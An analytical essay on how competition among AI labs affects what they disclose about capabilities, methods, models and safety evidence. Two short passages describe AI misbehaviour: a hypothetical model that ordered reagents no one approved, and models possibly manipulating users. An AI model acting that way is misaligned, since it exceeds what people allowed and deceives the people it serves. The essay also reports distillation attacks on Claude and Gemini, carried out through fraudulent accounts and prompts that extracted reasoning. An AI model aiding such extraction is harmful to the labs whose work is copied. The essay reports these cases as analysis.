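# How competition between AI labs affects what they disclose about capabilities

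## What labs can reveal and what competition changes

Frontier developers, usually called labs, are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft also trains its own large models. In China, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are close behind, and several Chinese labs publish open weights, releasing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from what the labs choose to disclose, and the labs make that choice while competing with one another.

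Competing labs release models quickly, and none leads for long. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a list of releases in an Indian newspaper, includes 44 major models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta brought out in 2026 up to 18 November, twelve of them in the last six weeks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard that both companies cite. OpenAI released a new flagship model about a week after Anthropic's.

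*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists several things labs may be racing towards: artificial general intelligence, AI that improves itself, talent, the best models, or just the models that score best on tests. Labs also compete for business customers and for the capital that pays for everything else. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead at mid-year largely to its early focus on business customers, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the race to go public as a race for chips, data centers and talent. A lead earns money only briefly. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter, while open models trail closed ones by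 about four months on average. A lab in that position has good reason both to show off a new model at once and to hide whatever would help a rival catch up.

### Five things a lab can show or hide

In a hypothetical example, a lab called Northgate has a model called Heron. When a user types in a molecule, Heron writes the laboratory procedure for making it.

Northgate can reveal that the capability *exists*, as when its chief executive tells a conference only that a Northgate model now plans syntheses. It can reveal the capability *level*, which is what the model can do and how well. For example, Heron's procedures worked in 62 of 100 trials, while experienced chemists managed 48. It can reveal the *method*, which is the architecture, data, training procedure or other know-how behind the capability. The valuable part of Heron's method is a record of 40,000 failed experiments that Northgate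 bought from a bankrupt drug company. Northgate can also share *the model itself*, or keep it as an internal model, which it has trained and may be using but has not released. It might give access only to six drug companies, which is a restricted release. It might also sell access to anyone or publish the weights. Finally, it can reveal *safety evidence*, such as how often Heron helped testers who asked for a nerve agent under a false name, and what happened on the night it ordered reagents that no one had approved.

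Northgate can combine these in almost any way. It can announce Heron and its success rate, keep quiet about the failed experiments, sell to the six companies and tell only a regulator about the reagents. It can also release the model but hide the capability, by selling Heron as a general assistant and leaving customers to discover the chemistry themselves. Northgate also chooses the timing. If Heron works in March and outsiders can first observe what it does in September, the deployment lag is six months. In Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted labs to disclose a capability soon after they notice it, so that the public has longer to prepare.

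Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* divides the subject differently, distinguishing openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. The first three all count as method here, because a rival can use any of them to build the same thing.

### Secrecy about achievements and secrecy about techniques

The most important of these distinctions is between method, meaning how something was achieved, and level, meaning what was achieved. Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs* retells how physicists in the United States found signs that a splitting uranium atom releases further neutrons. Some of them wanted to hide this achievement from the Nazis while continuing the research. The Manhattan Project later hid both its existence and its techniques. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb works, but the United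 States still kept secret how to build one.

Keeping techniques secret stops rivals from catching up, while keeping achievements secret stops them from knowing whether they are behind and leaves governments and the public equally ignorant. A health ministry that wants to prepare for Heron needs to know what Heron can make, but it doesn't need the training data. So a lab can, in principle, tell the public most of what people need to know while keeping secret most of what rivals want.

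In practice, it is hard to disclose what a model can do without also disclosing something about how to build it. When a lab reveals that something works, its competitors learn which line of research to fund and gain an argument to put to investors. An assessor may also need to know part of the method to judge whether a model is safe. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that secrecy, though an obvious defence against spies, may add to the risks from AI by making the systems more opaque.

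OpenAI ran something like a test of the distinction in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the log-perplexity of several OpenAI models, which measures how well they predict text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. The model reads a text it has not trained on, here a sample of OpenAI's own code, and at each step assigns a probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, the typical probability on the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the recent model.

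That is a level with no recipe attached, and outsiders learned a good deal from it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line through the figures and found log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, some seven times faster. They work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. OpenAI's data also included an internal model, so the release disclosed the existence and level of a system that outsiders could not use. But some method slipped out too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed how little the score had moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come almost entirely from later stages of training. A rival could draw the same conclusion about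 where the effort had paid off. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the test text is small.)

### Channels

The same fact can reach very different people depending on how it gets out.

| Channel | What it usually carries | Who learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Method, with results to back it | Everyone in theory; in practice mostly rivals and academics, who can reproduce it |
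| Announcement or blog post | Existence, and results of the lab's choosing | Customers, investors, press, rivals |
| System card (some labs say model card): a lab's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards | Level and safety evidence | Researchers, regulators, rivals |
| Product | The model itself, and its level to anyone who tests it | Customers, and any rival who buys access |
| Private briefing or report | Potentially all five, including facts about internal models | Governments and auditors |
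| Securities filing | Business risks and dependence on new models | Investors first, then everybody |
| Leak | Existence and a rough idea of level, without proof | Press and rivals |

Private disclosure has the most room to grow. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labs publish high-level summaries about the models they use in-house and give the sensitive detail to regulators or auditors under confidentiality agreements. For instance, a lab would say publicly that its models write training data, but tell only an auditor which pipeline the data feeds. A stronger arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a lab's internal models and development work. Governments may also come to learn about frontier models routinely before the public does. Siegler mentions a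 White House plan to vet these models before their wide release.

Securities filings are new for the labs that began as start-ups. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and they include the risk that insiders pass information to outsiders.

### What a lab gains and what it pays

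Showing a capability brings in customers, or labs believe it does. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to the company's most capable models rose 3.5 times per active business user between April and November 2026, against 1.4 times for all requests. Across 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and marketing, use of the top models tended to grow faster where a new model had improved more on a benchmark of that department's work, with a correlation of 0.34. A correlation of that size across 19 points could easily be chance, and the company studied only its own customers. The shift towards stronger models looks solid, but the evidence that better scores cause it is still weak.

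Investors want evidence that a lab is still at the front, and so do recruits, who would rather join the company with the best model. Both audiences reward selective disclosure, which means publishing favourable results and leaving out unfavourable ones. Disclosure can also earn a lab credibility, though this benefit is subtler. Miles Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that even competitors benefit when a lab can prove that it takes precautions, because they then have less reason to cut corners to keep up. Disclosure can also give a lab influence over policy. Along with his figures, Pachocki proposed that labs agree on perplexity limits and not cross them until they reach set safety milestones. This is a form of pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability development so that safety work can keep up, and a lab that supplies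 the measure has a strong influence on how the industry uses it.

Disclosure also has what accountants call a proprietary cost, the loss a lab suffers when rivals learn something from it. Charnock and colleagues note that a lab that reports how it divides its computing power may tip off competitors to a new training run well before release, and one that describes how it uses models in-house may give them an idea. Releasing the model also exposes the lab to misuse by customers and to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the released model's outputs to copy its abilities. Disclosure can also lead to regulation. After Anthropic revealed in April 2026 what its unreleased Claude Mythos model could do to widely used software, the Trump administration took on the role of industry gatekeeper, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.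 Finally, disclosure can embarrass a lab, mostly when it involves safety evidence.

Disclosure can also cause harm outside the lab. Charnock and colleagues worry that if one lab reveals that it has shifted a large amount of computing power to internal research, the others may feel compelled to speed up their own.

Competition gives labs more reason both to disclose and to withhold, so its effect on openness depends on what is being disclosed. Customers and investors respond to learning that a capability exists and how strong it is, and this information helps rivals relatively little. Details of the method would help rivals a great deal, and hardly any customer cares about them. Competition is therefore likely to make labs publicize their results more and their methods less. It gives them reasons both to release the model itself and to withhold it, because a lab earns money by selling access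 but may gain a research lead by keeping its best model internal. AI researchers are unsure what labs will do. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. Those who doubted that such models would stay internal cited commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting.

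### Inferring motive

Suppose a lab called Northgate limits its model Heron to six drug companies and explains that a wider release might help poisoners. That may well be true, but the restriction also keeps Heron's outputs away from rivals who would train their own models on them, and it may let Northgate charge more. A lab that cared only about preventing poisonings and a lab that cared only about profit could both make this choice, and both would give the safety reason. So the explanation is almost no evidence about which kind of lab Northgate is.

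Labs can have both safety and commercial reasons for withholding something. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and that Anthropic sells it only to organisations it has verified. This restriction keeps a dangerous tool from criminals, and it is also a sensible way to serve large clients. Google DeepMind's embargo on some of its research papers could also be explained by either motive. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) listed both code tied to proprietary infrastructure and systems open to misuse as legitimate things to withhold. Both motives are probably present in most cases, so it is more useful to ask which one a lab would put first if they conflicted.

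Choices that put a lab at a disadvantage can be evidence of its motives. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender if it fails to make good on them. A public promise to test every model is one example, because breaking it damages the lab's reputation. Other signals cost money upfront, such as a large investment in testing facilities, or continuously, such as ongoing verification by outsiders. It is hard to measure how much a lab gives up. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* described figures like Pachocki's as closely guarded trade secrets, and OpenAI admitted that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Mowshowitz thanked the company for making a real sacrifice. But Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that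 since OpenAI had released the numbers, they could not be very sensitive commercially. If Calvin is right, the release is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives.

A lab's silence is no easier to interpret. Microsoft soon published its own figure, 0.819, on OpenAI's test text, but Anthropic published nothing. Mowshowitz offered a legal explanation: the company had just gone public, was in a legally restricted quiet period until 14 December, and risked lawsuits over any number it had left out of its prospectus. Without that explanation, readers might suspect that Anthropic was protecting its competitive position.

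A change of policy after a rival moves is better evidence, but it can still be ambiguous. If Northgate opens Heron to everyone a week after a competitor releases something similar, perhaps its safety reason was never sincere, or perhaps it was sincere but no longer applied because poisoners could now go to the competitor. It would be easier to tell if Northgate had published beforehand when it would lift the restriction. Otherwise, one can check whether it also lifted restrictions that could still have prevented harm after the rival's release.

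Outsiders can also compare what a lab tells different audiences. In its prospectus Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". This reveals less than an admission against interest normally would, because lawyers put every conceivable risk into such documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was downplaying its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic also states in the prospectus that the call by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". That is compatible with wanting all labs to slow down together, but a casual reader of the call might have assumed that Anthropic was promising more.

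A lab's refusal to disclose something even in private may reveal the most about its motives. Rivals and criminals can't exploit a confidential report to an auditor, provided the auditor keeps it secure. If Northgate withholds the reagent incident even from an auditor, concerns about helping rivals or enabling misuse are poor explanations, and fear of embarrassment or of the regulator is likelier.

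## Why labs publish fewer methods, and who still does

A lab that publishes a method usually shortens its own lead. Its rivals learn that the approach works without having to run the experiments themselves. They then train a similar model, often for less money because chips and software have improved in the meantime, and the lab's customers can switch to them. But how much a paper helps depends on what each rival was missing, and in the best-documented case the strongest rivals already had most of the technical means.

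### What rivals learned from GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in a May 2020 paper that gave its architecture and training settings. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 report by Ben Cottier for the think tank Rethink Priorities, traces how similar models spread afterwards, using nine models including GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper. Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, which performed about as well and which approved researchers could download.

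Cottier estimates that the computing for GPT-3 cost about $49 million in total, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, and that the computing for Meta's replication cost about $6 million. Better chips explain part of the difference, and he credits published research and free software with making replication technically easier.

The individual details in the GPT-3 paper saved rivals fairly little. GPT-3's hyperparameters are the settings OpenAI fixed before training, such as how far the model adjusts its weights at each step. Labs find good values by trial and error, mostly on smaller models. Cottier estimates that a full list saves a replicator about 8% of its computing cost (90% interval 1% to 20%), or roughly half a million dollars on Meta's budget. OpenAI kept its training code private, and he guesses that Meta lost two weeks because it had no ready-made code. EleutherAI,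 a research collective with far fewer resources, lost about two months for the same reason and had not matched GPT-3 when he wrote.

Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they hadn't recognized how useful it would be or how predictably larger models would perform better. They learned this from GPT-3's results, and both went on to build their own models. He thinks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities sped up development the most in the cases he studied, ahead of sponsored computing power and free software tools. He estimates that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the scaling research behind it, it would have taken about six months for someone else to make the same discovery, with a range of one to eighteen months.

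This complicates the advice to publish the level of capability and hide the method. When a result is surprising, the strongest rivals most need to know the level, so a lab that publishes only its scores still gives them the most useful information. The effect is probably weaker in 2026, because every lab now believes that larger training runs are worthwhile and more often lacks a particular technique. Cottier's ranking of the causes is probably more reliable than his estimates, which he warns often span an order of magnitude. He also warns that he generalises from a handful of cases in one narrow field.

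Labs had reasons to publish anyway. Researchers build careers on papers, so a lab that lets its staff publish finds it easier to hire, and other people take a result more seriously when they can reproduce it. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues add in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that sharing findings can bring in investment. But they also note that a lab can publish withheld work later and can't take back a published paper, so a lab that is unsure what a method is worth will tend to wait. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper by nine, and he thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models. He was 70% confident that the three leading developers at the time, Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more closed, and OpenAI did so within months.

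### The turn to secrecy

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) contains a great deal about what the model could do and very little about how OpenAI made it. It reports that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. It also discloses that GPT-4 is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and that OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data and then tuned it with human feedback. OpenAI left out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

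One piece of method did get in. Shortly after the training run started, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, by extrapolating from much smaller models. It fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power that goes into training, L is the loss, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. With b negative, the loss falls towards c as C grows. Models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power were enough to fix the curve, and the prediction turned out to be accurate. OpenAI plotted the result in units that set GPT-4's own computing power to 1, so outsiders could see the shape of the curve but not how much the model had taken to train. A rival could still conclude that small experiments predict the results of enormous ones, which is close to what Google and DeepMind had been missing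 in 2020.

OpenAI's two reasons, competition and safety, are hard to separate because they concern the same readers. A parameter count is useful only to organisations that can afford to train a model of that size, not to criminals, and most such organisations were OpenAI's competitors. If the safety worry was that more developers would build dangerous systems sooner, then keeping rivals behind was the safety measure. However, OpenAI planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing both reasons against the scientific value of transparency, which suggests that its policy was not purely commercial.

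Anthropic gave a reason that doesn't depend on its own lead. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published the same month, says the company generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. Anthropic was happy to publish safety research, but conceded that the boundary between the two is blurry. For example, training a model on human feedback makes it both better behaved and easier to sell. Anthropic believes the technique was safety research, but people in the field still argue about that.

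A lab that withholds capabilities research to avoid speeding up the field would have withheld the same research if it only wanted to protect its lead. The two motives would lead to different decisions about a method that has no commercial use to the lab but would help the field move faster. A lab worried about the pace of progress would keep the method quiet, while a lab worried about its rivals would have little reason not to publish it and take the credit. Outsiders almost never see such a case, because they don't know what a lab has found and shelved.

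DeepMind's change came later and looks more plainly commercial. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former research scientists, that the lab had made it harder to publish. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers told the newspaper that the lab was most reluctant to publish papers that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look worse than other models. A current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer today, the architecture that Google published in 2017 and that OpenAI used to build ChatGPT.

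DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the lab blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other AI systems to avoid seeming hostile. DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

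These practices protect different things. An embargo on a new technique protects a technical lead. Withholding a comparison that Gemini loses protects Gemini's reputation and skews the published record in its favour. Blocking a paper about a rival's vulnerabilities doesn't protect any lead DeepMind has, and it leaves the rival's users exposed to a flaw they don't know about, unless somebody tells the rival privately. Competition helps explain all three practices, but only the embargo fits the simple explanation that labs withhold papers so rivals can't use them to catch up.

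The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, has since confirmed the general direction. He told Semafor that because of commercial pressure "some of those things can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). It is less clear how far the policy reaches. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of a Norwegian start-up doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, as readily. But the six-month rule covers generative AI and may well not apply to a protein model.

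### Learning from a model's answers

Withholding a paper doesn't completely protect a method, because a rival can learn from the product. The hypothetical Northgate's model, Heron, writes laboratory procedures. A competitor could open an account, send Heron 100,000 molecules, and train its own model to reproduce the procedures Heron returns. The competitor would get much of the benefit of the 40,000 failed experiments that made Heron good without ever seeing them. This technique is called distillation, and labs routinely and legitimately use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

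A distiller gains more if it can also see how the model reached its answer. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a long series of intermediate steps, before they reply. A student model trained on these steps can copy them instead of having to work them out from the final answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, and announced that users would see only a model-written summary of the chain of thought. The company listed user experience and "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Another reason was safety. OpenAI wants to read the raw steps for signs that a model is manipulating its users, which requires leaving them unpolished, so they may contain things a company wouldn't want to show customers.

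OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the steps has disadvantages. Users who can't see the steps can't check them, for one.

Labs soon had particular rivals in mind. After DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, OpenAI accused the company of distilling OpenAI's models to make it. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* notes that DeepSeek's own paper on R1 explains how to train a small model on a large one's reasoning. Anthropic made much more detailed accusations a year later. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, had together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

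| Lab | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main abilities that the lab sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading of answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that could have led there. This is a way to obtain reasoning even when a model's chain of thought is hidden. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a checklist. Such grades can be used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.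 A lab that releases a model may therefore have only a day before a rival starts learning from it.

Google reported something similar the same month. It found "commercially motivated" actors trying to copy Gemini by prompting it, more than 100,000 times in a single session, according to Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026). Google considers this intellectual property theft, which Ars Technica calls a somewhat loaded position.

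Anthropic's claim that the traffic came from these labs is credible. The company traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other data that only it and its partners can see, and in MiniMax's case it also matched the timing to the lab's public product plans. There is much less evidence for the further claim that the labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The number of exchanges doesn't measure what a rival learned from them, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the total. Anthropic also uses the finding to argue for export controls on chips, which would slow down the same competitors. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation in Fortune, placed it in a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

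Anthropic responded with software to detect hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill, which is a sign of distillation. It tightened its checks on the education, research and start-up accounts that distillers most often exploit, and began sharing its findings with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. It is also working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training other models without making them worse for honest customers. None of these defences is as complete as not releasing the model, and the last would be the hardest for outsiders to judge because it changes what the model shows so that other models can learn less from it.

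### How much labs still disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the broadest measure of openness, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company gets one point for each of 100 specific things it discloses about its main model, such as where the training data came from, how much computing power the training took or how many people use the product. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

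The 2025 edition scored thirteen companies. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Anthropic got 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens after release. The average score fell from 2024 partly because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, all of which scored below the average. The index is therefore good evidence that the big labs disclose little about their methods, but weaker evidence of how fast their disclosure is declining. It also doesn't show why companies withhold information, since a company loses the same point whether it fears a rival, fears a copyright lawsuit or doesn't want to spend time on the form.

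A lab can publish a model's weights without being transparent. DeepSeek scored 32 for transparency, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26, although all three had released models that anyone could download. Weights reveal little about the data or the failed experiments behind a model, and open-weight labs also keep some of their methods secret.

As far as anyone can measure, followers aren't falling further behind the leading labs, as they should be if secrecy works. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. In November 2022, thirty months after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and a model tuned for well-known tests may look closer to the frontier than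 it is. Still, the gap shrank a great deal over the years when the leading labs stopped publishing.

Followers might have caught up even faster if the leaders had kept publishing. Methods may also now spread through distillation and through staff who change jobs, or the followers may have more money and talent than in 2020. Nobody has established how much each of these explanations accounts for. With a lag of four months, DeepMind's six-month embargo looks commercially well chosen, because an open model may already match the one a paper describes by the time the paper appears.

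### Why followers publish more than leaders

A leading lab earns money because nobody else sells anything as good. A lab a few months behind has less to protect and can benefit from giving its work away. Publishing can help it recruit, because engineers like to work where outsiders can see what they do. Developers who build on a free model write tools for it, find its bugs and get used to it, and some later pay for hosting or support.

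A lab that is behind can also publish to hurt the leader. Suppose the leading lab charges $10 for a quantity of text that costs it $2 to generate, and a follower publishes the weights of a model that is nearly as good. Any hosting company can download them and sell the same quantity for $3, since it has no research to pay for. The leader must then stay visibly ahead or cut its price, which leaves it less money to develop its next model. The follower gives up much less revenue than the leader loses. This strategy is most attractive to a company that makes its money elsewhere, as Meta does from advertising and Alibaba does from online shopping and cloud computing.

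DeepSeek fits this account well. It published R1's weights and a paper on the training, let users read the chain of thought that OpenAI was hiding, and charged $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed protects a company only briefly, that DeepSeek loses little by publishing, and that publishing attracts talent. But he also described openness as more cultural than commercial, and the low price may have owed more to efficient engineering than to any plan to hurt OpenAI. If Anthropic's allegations are right, another explanation is that a lab that got part of its model's ability from a competitor's outputs spent less on developing it and can more easily afford to give it away.

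Other Chinese labs, including Alibaba and Moonshot, have also published strong models. They have another reason to do so, because open weights let them reach customers who don't trust them. A German hospital that would never send patient records to a server in China, for example, can run a Chinese model on its own machines. Most of the strongest open-weight labs are both Chinese and behind the leaders, so it is hard to tell whether they publish because of their position in the race or in the world market.

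Meta is a better test because it is American. At first it behaved as the theory predicts a follower would. It shared its replication of GPT-3 with researchers, then published the weights of its Llama models for years. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that Meta could afford this because selling access to models was not its business. In April 2026 it replaced Llama with Muse Spark, which is closed, and in August it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. By most measures Meta was still a follower in April, so under the simple rule that followers publish, it should have stayed open. Perhaps it thought it was about to catch up, or had begun to want revenue from the models themselves. Zuckerberg had also written in 2025 that more powerful systems would make Meta careful about what it chose to open, a safety reason that was also convenient for Meta.

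Muse Glimmer suggests that Meta now decides model by model what to publish. OpenAI, which is ahead of Meta in the race, has done the same. In August 2025 it published the weights of two gpt-oss models, both weaker than its best. A lab's position in the race is therefore a better guide to what it does with its best model than to whether it publishes anything, though Muse Spark is an exception even to that.

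### What secrecy costs in staff

If publishing attracts researchers, a lab that stops publishing should have trouble keeping them, as DeepMind has. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the hires that these ten companies made in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but in 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them. Zeki found no steeper decline at any other major lab, in any region.

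Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. One anonymous researcher who left told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing is "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some left directly because of the rules.

But much else changed besides the publication rules. The five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan blamed the departures on cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public, falling morale, and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Fortune (2026) had reported earlier in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines and that staff were openly fighting the company over defence contracts. DeepMind had also turned from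 open-ended science towards building products, a shift that ITdaily dates to its 2023 merger with Google's other AI lab. That shift could have caused both the rules and the departures, in which case the two would occur together even if no one left because of the rules.

Comparing DeepMind with its competitors makes the link look weaker still. Anthropic announced in 2023 that it would generally not publish capabilities research, and in 2025 it hired 22 people for each one who left. OpenAI, which had disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, hired 5.7 per departure. These figures cover a whole year, while DeepMind's cover single quarters, and young, fast-growing companies have few people who have been there long enough to leave. Secrecy evidently doesn't stop a lab from recruiting if it offers enough else. A change in the rules may be worse than strict rules from the start, because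 it disappoints people who joined on other terms. One former engineer told Nolan that those who came before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and suddenly had to build products for Google.

A better test would compare people inside DeepMind. If the rules drove people out, departures should have risen after the change mainly in generative AI, which the embargo covers, and mainly among researchers whose papers the lab had delayed. Zeki's data offer slight evidence of this. Specialists in language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of the people who left over twelve months and 15.6% of those who joined. But these are the specialists rivals most want to hire, so the same pattern would be likely even without the embargo.

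The departures also matter for secrecy because people take what they know with them. Of those who left DeepMind over those twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, was going to OpenAI, after Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring back him and part of his start-up's team. When Albergotti asked people at leading labs whether secrecy slows the field down, they tended to say no, because staff move so quickly that the labs might as well publish. But Hassabis thinks the retreat from open research is one of the things holding back progress. Both views may be right, for different ideas, because a new hire can explain a trick to colleagues in an afternoon, but a paper also reaches the thousands of researchers outside the frontier labs.

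## Why labs announce results early and selectively

Labs that no longer publish how they build their models still hurry to announce what the models achieve, even though no law requires it and rivals learn something from every announcement. Economists explain such voluntary disclosure by what customers conclude about a company that stays silent.

### Why silence looks like weakness

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the argument in 1981. Suppose each lab knows the quality x of its own model, while outsiders know only that x is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. A lab can publish x or say nothing, but it can't publish a false number. Customers value a lab at x if it publishes x, and at the average quality of all the silent labs if it says nothing.

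Suppose labs' models are worth anywhere from 0 to 100, spread evenly, and customers can't tell which are better. If every lab stays silent, customers value each model at the average, 50. A lab whose model is worth 80 then loses 30 by staying silent, so it publishes its results, as does every other lab above 50. The labs that are still silent now average 25, so those between 25 and 50 do better by publishing too. That lowers the average of the silent labs to 12.5, and the process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every lab except the very worst has published. The labs in the bottom half would have preferred that every lab stay silent, but they can't stop the better labs from publishing.

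### What disclosure costs

Robert Verrecchia added the proprietary cost in 1983. Suppose publishing costs every lab a fixed amount c. A lab that publishes is left with x − c. If the labs below some cut-off t stay silent, customers value them at t/2. A lab exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way, so

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

Labs below 20 stay silent when the cost is 10, and labs below 60 do when it is 30. At a cost of 50 or more, no lab publishes. The cut-off rises twice as fast as the cost because each better lab that goes quiet raises customers' opinion of silent labs. Silence still suggests weakness, but less precisely. When the cost is 30, customers can't tell a lab at 59 from a lab at 3.

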